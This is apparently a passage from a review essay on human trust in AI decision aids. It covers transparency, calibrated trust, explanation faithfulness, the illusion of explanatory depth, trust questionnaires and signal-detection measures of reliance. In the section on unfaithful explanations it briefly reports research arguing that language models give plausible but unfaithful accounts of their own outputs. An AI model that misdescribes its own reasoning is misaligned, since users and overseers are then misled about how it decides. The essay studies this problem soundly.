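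But that argument works only because the aid is better than the officer. If the same display accompanied an aid that was right 60% of the time, an officer who followed all its advice would go from 75 right decisions in 100 to 60. A designer who counts higher trust as success cannot tell these cases apart, and has an incentive to make displays persuasive. Disclosure may not even increase trust. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence that interpretability raises trust as mixed, and argue that people infer how trustworthy a system is from limited cues, which need not reflect its performance.

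Chen and colleagues' goal of calibrated trust avoids this problem. They want trust to be high for a perfectly reliable aid, moderate for a somewhat unreliable one and low for an unreliable one, and do not expect it to rise with transparency. The designer then needn't decide in advance whether trust should rise or fall, because an accurate display should raise it in people who underrate the aid and lower it in those who overrate it.

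The weakness is in the middle category. The coastguard's aid is somewhat unreliable, but moderate trust in it is never quite right, because the officer should always follow it in clear weather and never in fog. An officer who shows moderate trust by following most of its recommendations, whatever the weather, does worse than one who trusts it completely. So trust has to vary from case to case, as Chen and colleagues' example of the vehicle and the terrain suggests. They also expect trust in an unreliable aid to fall only if the operator "understands" that it is unreliable, and a display cannot guarantee that understanding.

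High trust is not always a sign of poor judgement either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research. If they are right, a display that only made operators more suspicious might not help them catch more errors.

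In *A Point of View*, ten years after her Reith lectures on trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wondered whether the usual question, "How can we restore trust?", is the right one. For O'Neill, the aim should be trustworthiness. Trust is worth having only in people and institutions that deserve it, so a campaign to increase trust could do harm if it led people to trust those that don't.

The coastguard example supports her priorities. If engineers raised the aid's accuracy in fog from 50% to 75%, an officer could get 91 cases right by always following it, without having to notice a symbol or interpret it correctly. That is as many as the officer who understands the original aid perfectly. If they raised it to 95%, the officer who always followed it would get 95 right.

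However, a trustworthy aid helps only if people use it. Everett and colleagues point out that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but cannot program people's trust in it, because people form their own impressions. An officer who remembers the old version might keep rejecting the improved aid in fog, and would need evidence that it had changed. Until someone improves the aid, the officer still has to decide what to do with its advice. Aiming for trustworthiness therefore changes the purpose of disclosure but doesn't remove the need for it. The display should give the officer evidence for judging the aid, whether that raises or lowers the officer's trust.

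### Is transparency a condition of trust?

The philosopher von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, makes the stronger claim that people cannot properly judge an AI system trustworthy without transparency. The argument starts from the difference between relying on someone and trusting them. A customer relies on a barista to make the right drink, which requires only that the barista be competent. Trust also makes a person vulnerable to betrayal, so it requires good reason to believe that the other party will act on that person's behalf.

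Suppose a broker knows that an investor cares about climate change but puts the investor's money into coal and earns a good return. The broker was competent, but the investor may still feel betrayed by how the money was made. To judge beforehand whether the broker deserved trust, the investor would have needed some insight into how and why the broker makes decisions. Von Eschenbach argues that the same applies to AI wherever something of moral importance is at stake.

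One example is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted future illnesses, including diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer, better than simpler algorithms or people did. But the researchers couldn't tell how it reached its predictions, so a doctor couldn't explain to patients what was putting them at risk. On von Eschenbach's account, people might reasonably rely on Deep Patient but would lack grounds to trust it.

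To meet this standard of transparency, people need only the reason for a particular decision. A full description of someone's brain wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust that person, and von Eschenbach doesn't ask for the equivalent from a machine. A patient can trust a doctor without studying the biology of the disease, as long as the doctor seems competent and has the patient's interests in mind.

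Such reasons also have a practical use. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a paper on medical AI distinguishes believing an opaque algorithm's output from acting on it. The paper concludes that even a reliable algorithm's output is rarely enough to justify a diagnosis or treatment, because the physician has to interpret it using knowledge of the patient's situation. Interpreting the output is much easier if the physician can see which facts the algorithm has already taken into account.

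One objection is that this sets a double standard, since people's thinking is largely hidden, even from themselves, yet others trust them. Von Eschenbach replies that trust properly applies to the whole arrangement of people and technology around the program, not to the program alone. In a hospital, the patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who can interpret the program's explanations. The patient then gets the reasons in ordinary language, as with any other medical decision.

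This reply gives up part of the original claim. If patients can trust a diagnosis from a program they don't understand, then the person who trusts does not need transparency, provided that the chain ends with someone who understands the program. With a system like Deep Patient, the technician may know no more about the reasons for a diagnosis than the doctor does. Each would then be passing on confidence that nobody had grounds for.

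The claim is also about trust in a moral sense, which is richer than Madsen and Gregor's. Under their definition, a good record could give the coastguard officer enough confidence to act, with no insight into how the aid works. A record can even be relevant to moral questions. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that several US courts use to predict reoffending, was much more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Later analyses questioned its conclusions about bias, as von Eschenbach notes. Still, people can compare error rates without the formula behind the scores, using only the scores and what the defendants went on to do.

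### Trust where explanation runs out

Truong and colleagues reverse the usual order, in which people trust a system because someone has explained it. They argue that people sometimes have to trust because an explanation isn't possible in the time available. In their mathematical model, an explainer tries to connect a new idea to something the listener already knows. The explainer has a network of N_R concepts, including the new one, and shares N_K of them with the listener, but doesn't know which ones. So the explainer has to try them one at a time. Even if every concept connects directly to every other, which is the easiest case, the expected number of attempts is

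N_R / (N_K + 1).

With 300 concepts, of which 29 are shared, an explanation takes 10 attempts on average. With only two shared concepts, it takes 100.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they hoped. If they start with no idea how much they share, the next concept has a one-half chance of working at first and about a one-third chance after one failure. If a successful explanation is worth 10 units to them and each attempt takes time worth 4, the first attempt is worth making because its expected value is 5. The second has an expected value of about 3.3, so it makes sense to stop, even though a shared concept may well exist.

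Truong and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who has to explain a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The engineer could compare it to asking for several second opinions, which the doctor would understand immediately. But if the engineer starts with the mathematics, they may run out of time before thinking of the comparison. The doctor must then either reject advice that may be valuable or accept it on trust.

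They don't welcome this result, because someone who accepts an answer without understanding it can't easily adapt it to a new case or pass it on. They also worry that people will come to trust language models through explanations that sound convincing but are spurious, and will then ask for fewer explanations. They propose basing trust on a track record in a specific field, as people do with calculators.

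The model proves that explanation can fail under good conditions, but not how often it does. In the model, an explanation either succeeds or fails completely, while operators may need only a small part of one. It would be enough for the coastguard officer to know that half the aid's identifications in fog are wrong. This takes one sentence to say and doesn't require the officer to understand how the aid processes an image. Information about performance can be easy to convey even when the process can't be explained. The level of detail matters, however. "Right in 86% of cases" is an accurate track record for this aid, but it gives the officer no reason to treat fog differently.

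Wood goes further and argues that trust does not require transparency. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. If a military system had worked as intended in every one of a wide range of tests, its users could reasonably consider it capable and reliable, even if it was opaque. Explanations are useful only to people who already trust both the system and its explanations. Wrong or misleading explanations may damage trust more than having no explanation.

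Wood thinks trust in such systems should come from familiarity, and compares their users to dog handlers. A handler learns through training and long acquaintance what a dog will do and when it is likely to misbehave, without knowing how its brain works. Pilots and tank commanders similarly learn to sense when something is wrong with their machines, often before they can say what.

Part of this disagreement is about the definition of transparency. Chen and colleagues include an agent's performance in theirs, so showing users the test results would count as transparency. Wood rejects the need to see the process. The tested system in the example has never failed, so the example also leaves out the hardest case, where users must learn when to reject a system's advice.

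Familiarity could help with an aid that does fail, if its user finds out what happened each time. The coastguard's aid makes 14 mistakes in 100 cases, 10 of them in fog, so an officer who always learned which ship it really was would probably notice the pattern. But familiarity can also increase confidence without improving predictions. Wood acknowledges that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do. He also accepts that some technical knowledge is necessary. In some jobs, people get very little feedback from experience. A loan officer who turns people down on an aid's advice never learns which of them would have repaid, so the officer could use the aid for years without discovering its mistakes about them.

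## Why displayed information may not be understood

A displayed fact can improve a decision only after the operator notices it, decodes it, fits it into a mental model of the aid, and applies it to the case at hand. The coastguard officer who took the fog symbol on the display to mean a special fog mode noticed the symbol but failed to decode it.

Some invented success rates show how small losses build up over these steps.

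| Step | What the officer does with the fog symbol | Success rate | Facts left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the symbol | 0.9 | 90 |
| Decode | Reads it as "the camera can't see well" | 0.8 | 72 |
| Fit into a mental model | Infers that the aid will identify ships less accurately | 0.8 | 58 |
| Apply | Doubts the identification now on the screen | 0.9 | 52 |

No step fails more than one time in five, but the officer uses only about 52% of what the display discloses (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52). This assumes that the failures are independent. The share could be as high as 80% if the facts that are hard to notice are also the ones that are hard to decode and use, and it would be 40% if every failure affected a different fact. Perfecting one step doesn't help much, since the officer would still use only 65% with flawless decoding.

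Adding items to a display can lower the first two rates, because the officer has more to search through and less time to interpret each item. Suppose the officer uses about five of the 10 facts on a display. The designer adds 10 more, and the noticing rate falls to 0.7 and the decoding rate to 0.6. The officer now uses about 30% of 20 facts, or six, which is slightly more in total, but the chance of using the fog symbol has dropped from 52% to 30%. If the two rates fell to 0.6 and 0.5, the officer would use only about four facts, fewer than before.

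The arithmetic understates the problem because it counts a misread fact as unused, when misreading can also do harm, as it did with the fog symbol. The steps also influence each other, since what people already believe about an aid affects what they look for on its display.

### Too much to read

The simplest reason operators may not understand displayed information is that they have no attention to spare. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, because the operator has more to read and process. They suggest that the system do some of this work, for instance by calculating a plan's chance of success so the operator doesn't have to estimate it. The National Academies also advise designers to save long explanations for times when the operator is less busy.

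Another remedy is to combine several facts in one picture. Umanath and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, compared tables and graphs with schematic faces, which are simple drawings whose features each stand for a different number. When people had more information, they performed better with the faces than with graphs or tables, and graphs were no better than tables. A viewer can probably take in a face as a whole. Combining facts may help people notice them but also make them harder to decode, as with the icon that used panels and colours to show five kinds of evidence.

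If an operator misunderstands a display because of workload, they should understand it when they have more time or less to do. An operator who still misreads the display's fog symbol after looking at it for a minute with nothing else to do is misreading it for some other reason. Results from simulator studies differ on how much transparency adds to workload.

### A format that does not suit the task

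Suppose the coastguard officer wants to know how often the aid was right in fog last March. The officer can read the figure directly from a table, but would have to estimate it from the height of a line on a graph. A line graph is more useful for checking whether the aid has been getting worse since the spring, because it shows the trend, which the officer would otherwise have to work out by comparing a column of numbers.

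Cognitive fit theory, proposed by information systems researcher Iris Vessey in 1991, holds that people solve problems faster and more accurately when the format emphasises the kind of information the task needs. Tables suit "symbolic" tasks, which need exact values, while graphs suit "spatial" tasks, which need relationships between values. When format and task don't match, people have to convert the information in their heads before they can use it. *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* (Bačić and Henry, 2018) reviews the theory and the more than 50 papers that followed.

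In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) found that 128 MBA students did markedly better on symbolic tasks when the display format matched the task. The students also generally preferred tables to graphs. Vessey and Galletta concluded that giving managers the displays they want would do little to improve their decisions, and that designers should study the tasks.

A display that doesn't suit the task can make people less accurate without slowing them down, so speed alone doesn't show whether the display is working well. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, Dennis and Carte (1998) gave people either maps or tables. When the answer depended on which areas were next to each other, the people with maps were faster and more accurate than those with tables. When it didn't, they were still faster but less accurate.

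Why fit matters is less clear. The usual explanation is that a good fit saves mental effort, but few researchers had measured effort before Bačić and Henry did so with 68 people. In their study, fit affected effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected people's speed but not their accuracy. They also found unsupported and contradictory results in the earlier literature. Fit may well help for a reason other than the one the theory gives.

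*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) applies cognitive fit theory to explanations of AI predictions. Some explanations list the factors behind a prediction, while counterfactual ones give a change to the input that would have altered the prediction. A bank employee who has to tell a rejected applicant what to change needs the counterfactual, but one checking whether the program overlooked something may be better off with the list. Haag's meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanation type alone. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the best type depends on the task. It would count against the theory if one type were best for every task, or if the type made no difference to any task.

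### Missing background knowledge

Convoy operators could easily read the "one hour" shown next to RoboLeader's suggestion, but anyone who didn't know how long a hazard on that road usually lasts would have learned little from it. Chen and colleagues call the knowledge needed here a schema, a general understanding, gained through practice, of a kind of situation. They cite research in which expert chess players differed from novices in remembering search strategies and patterns.

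Explanations of AI predictions often demand technical knowledge too. A common kind uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction among the factors behind it. Suppose the average loan applicant has a 20% risk of default and this applicant has 35%. A chart of Shapley values might assign 12 of the 15 extra points to a missed payment and 3 to a low income. A loan officer could easily conclude that the risk would have been 23% without the missed payment. The chart doesn't support that conclusion, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on income, and a Shapley value averages a factor's effect over different combinations of factors. Chromik reports in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine-learning experts have difficulty interpreting these charts, and that adding text to the visual cues helps.

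Training can help, but it can go out of date if the system keeps learning. Users may also already have a wrong mental model, which is harder to address than having no model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes "knowledge shields", arguments learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding from evidence against it. An officer who believes the system has a special fog mode could dismiss each mistake in fog as bad luck.

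Designers can also try to reduce the training users need. Chen and colleagues recommend ecological interface design, which represents abstract properties in ways people understand without instruction, such as using a thicker line for a larger quantity.

A short lesson before the task can test whether people misunderstand the display because they lack background knowledge. If loan officers learn what a Shapley value is, answer questions about it correctly, and still misjudge the program as often as before, their errors were not due to a lack of that knowledge, though they may lack other background knowledge.

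### Explanations that seem not worth the effort

Some operators have the time and knowledge to study an explanation but decide not to, which can be sensible. Suppose that studying the explanation takes the coastguard officer 1 unit of effort, that a wrong identification does harm equivalent to 20 units of effort, and that studying lets the officer correct half of the aid's mistakes. In clear weather the aid is wrong 5% of the time, so studying prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 units of harm on average, which is less than the effort it takes. In fog the aid is wrong 50% of the time, so studying prevents 5 units of harm on average and is worth the effort.

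The officer should therefore skip the explanations in clear weather and study them in fog. However, an officer who thinks the aid is wrong 5% of the time in all weathers will also skip them in fog, including any that would have corrected this belief. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes a similar problem. After a few weeks with an AI assistant, users may ignore its explanations because they assume they know how it thinks, although their impression comes from superficial patterns in its behaviour.

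When reading an explanation takes too much time or effort, people leave it unread, which looks the same to an observer as a lack of attention. Offering a bonus for correct decisions should separate the two causes, because it gives people a reason to read more, though it can't create time for an operator who has none. If people have both the time and a bonus and still don't read more, the time and effort of reading are probably not what is stopping them. Records showing that they did study the explanation would rule out this cause more directly.

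One remedy is to prompt the officer to think first, by requiring an identification before showing the aid's. Any disagreement is then a good reason to look at the explanation. Another remedy is to put explanations behind a button, so they take up no attention until someone wants them. The National Academies treat it as an open question whether such information should appear on demand, continuously or in sequence.

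Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm made people feel they understood it, even if they never opened the explanation. This feeling could then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The researchers attribute this effect to a sense of empowerment.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

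People overestimate their understanding of things much simpler than algorithms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding of the items again.

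People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. A later estimate from two of the studies puts the drop at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices, in three studies with 607 people in total.

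One likely reason is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people make a related mistake with AI explanations. Someone who knows which facts about an applicant a program uses, and has seen how they affected a few predictions, may think they know how it will judge every applicant. The paper found that people who had studied such explanations rated their own understanding lower after a test of it.

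Unlike the other causes, the illusion hides a failure to understand rather than producing one. An operator who knows that a symbol is confusing can ask a colleague about it, but has no reason to ask if they are sure of the wrong meaning. Extra material can make this worse. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that it may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance.

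*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt the usual interpretation of the experiments, which is that explaining something exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. In three experiments, people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, then lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Ratings can also fall simply because people are giving them a second time, so two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing.

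The remedy is to ask operators to explain how the aid works before they rely on it. If this only makes them feel less knowledgeable in general, the coastguard officer might become warier of the aid in clear weather as well as in fog, and reject good advice. The wording of the request also matters. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes a study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which people became less sure that they understood a policy when they had to explain how it would work, but not when they listed their reasons for supporting it. Asking the officer "How does the aid identify a ship in fog?" is therefore more promising than asking "Why do you agree with it?"

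More time alone may not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 participants to rate their understanding of historical events. Giving some of them memory tasks and time pressure during the ratings had no direct effect on the size of the illusion. To rule out the illusion for a particular aid, a researcher would have to find that operators' ratings of their understanding match their scores on a test of it. An operator who scores badly but admits to being confused does not have the illusion.

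### Clear explanations that misdescribe the system

An operator can complete every step in the chain and still be wrong about the aid. Suppose the coastguard's aid identifies a ship as a trawler and gives the shape of its hull and the crane on its deck as the reasons. The officer understands this explanation, but the program is reacting to the gulls behind the ship, because most of the trawlers in its training pictures had gulls behind them.

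*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems convincing to users, and faithfulness, which is whether it reflects how the system reached its output. An explanation can also be clear, meaning easy to follow, without being convincing. The gull-spotting aid's explanation is clear and plausible but not faithful. Sarkar (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own output are also unfaithful, and calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

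Faithful explanations can also be unclear. Chromik and colleagues used a program that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. A printout of all 100 would be completely faithful, and anyone could follow a single tree, but nobody could feasibly work out from the printout how the whole program behaves. A Shapley chart is much easier to read because it leaves out most of the interactions between factors. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) points out that people are especially likely to misinterpret an explanation when they can't tell what it omits, and proposes pairing complementary explanations.

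Better graphics, more time and more training don't help when an explanation is unfaithful to how the aid works. They may do harm, because an officer who has learned that the aid looks at hulls and cranes will apply that belief more consistently. Engineers have to fix the problem, and they can test for it by editing the gulls out of a picture and checking whether the aid still identifies a trawler. Asking the officer how the aid will classify a yacht with gulls behind it, and then showing the aid such a picture, would be more useful than quizzing the officer on the explanation, because the officer would get full marks on the quiz.

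## How understanding and trust are measured

A quiz on the explanation and a question about the yacht with gulls would lead to opposite conclusions about the same coastguard officer. The officer might also rate the aid 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire and accept most of its advice, good and bad. If a study used only one of these measures, the display could appear to be a success or a failure depending on the measure.

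Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, see inconsistent measurement of trust in AI as a major obstacle to progress. Some studies measure users' confidence, others measure reliance, and others use a simple trust rating, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers also often adapt an existing questionnaire without testing whether the new version still works.

### Questionnaires that count understanding as trust

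Madsen and Gregor published a questionnaire with their definition of trust. It has 25 statements, five each on perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith, and personal attachment. Oduor (2006) reprints them all in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

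One of the understandability statements is "It is easy to follow what the decision aid does." The questionnaire doesn't check whether people who agree with it are right. Another describes people who know how to use the aid but "may not know exactly how the decision aid works", so someone can score highly for understandability while admitting to gaps in their knowledge. The faith statements include believing the aid's advice when it is unusual, and the attachment statements include feeling a sense of loss if the aid were unavailable. A coastguard officer who knew the aid worked poorly in fog would have good reason to disagree with some of these statements, so the highest possible score is not the ideal one.

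Suppose a new explanation makes operators feel that they understand the aid. It raises their answer to each of the five understandability statements by one point and changes nothing else. Their total trust score rises by five points because it includes felt understanding. A researcher who looked only at the total would report that the explanation had increased trust, even though the operators find the aid no more reliable than before and are no more inclined to believe it.

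The same overlap also affects correlations. If the five groups varied equally and were uncorrelated with each other, understandability would still correlate with the total at 1/√5, or about 0.45, because it makes up a fifth of the total. A correlation of this size between felt understanding and overall trust might therefore result only from how the total is calculated.

Including understandability is defensible, since people give it as a reason for trusting a system. But researchers can't use a total built from the suspected causes of trust to tell whether those factors cause it. They can avoid this problem by reporting the five groups separately, as Oduor did in an experiment where some participants saw the aid's algorithm.

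Larasati and colleagues report that Madsen and Gregor's scale has a Cronbach's alpha above 0.94. This statistic approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. A high alpha is little evidence of what a scale measures, because ten rewordings of "I like this aid" would also score high. The scale had poor criterion validity, meaning its scores were not closely related to an outside measure they should have matched.

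Larasati and colleagues developed a 16-item trust scale for people without expert knowledge, using medical AI as the test case. They had experts review the statements, interviewed members of the public about how they interpreted them, and ran the survey more than once. Their scale also includes perceived understandability as a factor in trust, so anyone using such a scale to evaluate explanations would have to watch for overlap between understanding and trust.

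### The Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, mostly keeps trust separate from understanding. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". None is about understanding, although one is about being familiar with the system.

Researchers used the scale for more than 20 years with little evidence that it worked. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested it on 540 people. Each person read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps customers choose a phone plan. Some read about a system that performed well or acted with integrity, and others about one that didn't. Trust scores were much higher for the better systems, by 1.5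 to 2.5 standard deviations. Scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system, even after accounting for age, education and general tendency to trust machines. With trust scores included, the statistical models explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions.

Twelve statements are too many to put to an operator every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version:

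- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

In two further studies, with 362 people, the short version also distinguished better assistants from worse ones. It predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. In one study its standardised coefficient was 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the full scale, and in the other its coefficient was slightly higher than the full scale's. None of its three statements mentions integrity, but scores still fell when the assistant lacked it.

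These results are good evidence that the scale detects large differences between systems, but not that it would detect the effect of one extra line on a display, which is usually much smaller. Participants never used the systems they read about. McGrath and colleagues measured intentions with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", and acknowledge that people do not always act as they intend. Some of the 70% probably comes from asking the same people similar questions a few minutes apart.

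It is also unclear whether the 12 statements should produce one score. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. In a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people, Scharowski and Perrig found that separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single factor. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but warn that the split may only reflect the negative wording of some statements.

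The difference matters because researchers usually reverse the five distrust answers and average all 12. Someone who has never used an aid, and so has no reason for confidence or suspicion, might answer 2 to everything and get an average of 3.7. Someone who finds the aid accurate but distrusts the company that sells it might answer 6 to everything and get 4.3. The averages are close, but these two people would probably react very differently to a display that disclosed who built the aid.

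Another possible drawback of repeated questions is that asking people about trust changes how they use the aid. *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks* (Schrills, 2025) includes a study of this possibility.

### Comparing trust with the system

A trust score describes the user, so it can't show by itself whether the system deserves that trust. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues propose a Trustworthiness Assessment Model that separates actual trustworthiness, which is how well the system meets a person's standards for a particular task, from perceived trustworthiness, which is how well the person thinks it does. They treat trust and trusting behaviour as later steps.

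Actual trustworthiness depends partly on who relies on the system. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert might need 95%. Trustworthiness can also differ between people with the same standard. If a system classifies melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, and a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require 90%, it is trustworthy only for the light-skinned patient.

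People infer trustworthiness from cues such as a published accuracy figure, an error they have seen or a company's logo. They can use every available cue well and still be wrong. For example, an officer who has used the aid only in clear weather may expect it to do as well in fog. Schlicker and colleagues would call this judgement justified but inaccurate, and they warn against blaming the user for it.

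They also criticise Jian and colleagues' scale for mixing different concepts. The item "The system has integrity" is a judgement of trustworthiness, while "I can trust the system" is about trust. Familiarity is a separate concept, since people can trust a system they have never used.

Trust scores and accuracy also have different units, so nobody can say whether an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7 is too high for an aid that is right 86% of the time. A researcher could instead ask the officer how many of 100 identifications in fog the aid will get right. If the aid gets 50 right, an answer of 95 is 45 too high. Asking the same question about clear weather would show whether the officer knows that the aid's accuracy differs between the two conditions.

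### Tests of comprehension and self-ratings

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know about their situation. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, for example where the nearest ship is, whether it is a threat and where it will be in two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's data, so the score does not depend on how much operators think they know.

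The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on operators to rate themselves. In its short form they rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demands on their attention (D) and the attention they had to give, or supply (S). The score is

U − (D − S).

An operator who answers 4, 6 and 4 scores 2. If traffic then gets lighter and the demand rating drops from 6 to 3, the score rises to 5, although the operator's rating of their own understanding hasn't changed. That rating is also flawed, because operators who missed a ship don't know to lower it.

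SAGAT has different weaknesses. It interrupts the task by freezing it, which can't be done on a real ship. The questions also test memory, and an operator who can't recall a ship's speed may know where to look it up. Above all, the questions are usually about the situation rather than the aid, like the commander's questions in the convoy study.

To test whether people understand the aid itself, a researcher can show them new cases and ask what the aid will recommend. The test should include plenty of cases the aid gets wrong. The coastguard's aid is right 86% of the time, so an expert who recognised every ship could predict 86 of 100 outputs by naming the ship, without knowing anything about the aid. The same expert would predict the other 14 incorrectly. Preferably, the test should also include cases like the yacht with gulls, where people with different beliefs about the aid would make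 different predictions.

Another test is to show people the aid's outputs and ask which are wrong. People can also pass this test by knowing about ships. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that counting only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion", since someone who marks everything as wrong catches them all. It recommends including statements that are true but surprising among the errors, and scoring people on whether they avoid marking these as wrong.

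Researchers can also ask people to choose the better of two models. Suppose one model recognises trawlers by their hulls and another by the gulls around them, and they are equally accurate on the original pictures. Someone who understood their explanations should expect the first to do better on new pictures. The test resembles the choice a manager makes when buying a model, but people can pass it by picking the model whose explanation sounds more sensible. That strategy fails when the explanations don't reflect how the models actually work. A single choice between two options is also weak evidence. If 20 people each guessed once, there would be about a 6% chance that at least 14 were right.

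It is much easier to ask people whether they agree that "I understand how the aid works" than to test their understanding. These ratings can't detect when people wrongly believe they understand, as in the illusion of explanatory depth. Schrills developed a more detailed scale, Subjective Information Processing Awareness, for how people experience automated information processing, but it also relies on self-report.

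Self-ratings are useful alongside a test, however, because they show which of the officers who fail know they are confused and which are sure they understand.

### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

Behaviour is easier to observe than trust or understanding, but counting how often people accept advice reveals little. Chen and colleagues analyse acceptance using signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks where an observer must tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. Accepting correct advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and overriding it with the right answer is a correct rejection. Their table also has an "error" row, which is not part of the standard theory.

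The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Two further measures come from these:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.95 becomes 1.64. The value d′ measures the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The value c measures their general reluctance to accept advice, and is negative for people who accept readily.

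Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 80 are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| d′ | 2.49 | 0 |
| c | −0.40 | −0.84 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 92 | 68 |

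Operators A and B both accept 80% of the advice from an aid that is right 80% of the time, so both look perfectly calibrated. But B cannot tell which advice is right, so only A benefits from being able to refuse it. B would make more right decisions, 80 out of 100, by accepting everything.

A high d′ doesn't show where the ability comes from. The coastguard officer who follows the aid only in clear weather accepts 76 of its 86 right identifications and 4 of its 14 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The whole score comes from knowing about fog, because this officer can't tell a right identification from a wrong one within either kind of weather. A researcher would have to calculate the rates for fog and clear weather separately to find this out.

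These measures also need a fair number of mistakes by the aid. Each convoy operator saw only six wrong suggestions, so accepting one more raised that person's false-alarm rate by 17 percentage points. If an operator accepts none of them, d′ is infinite and researchers have to apply a correction.

The best value of c depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. If the aid is right 80% of the time, and accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, an operator should reject advice only when the evidence is more than four times as likely if the advice is wrong as if it is right. If accepting wrong advice is instead eight times as bad, the operator should accept advice only when the evidence is at least twice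 as likely if the advice is right as if it is wrong.

Readers also have to check how each paper defines a hit. Chen and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, while *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts correcting an error. Switching definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c means a trusting operator under one definition and a suspicious one under the other.

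### Advice that changes someone's mind

People who accept an AI's advice may have reached the same answer without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance more narrowly than usual, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Reliance is undefined when the two answers agree.

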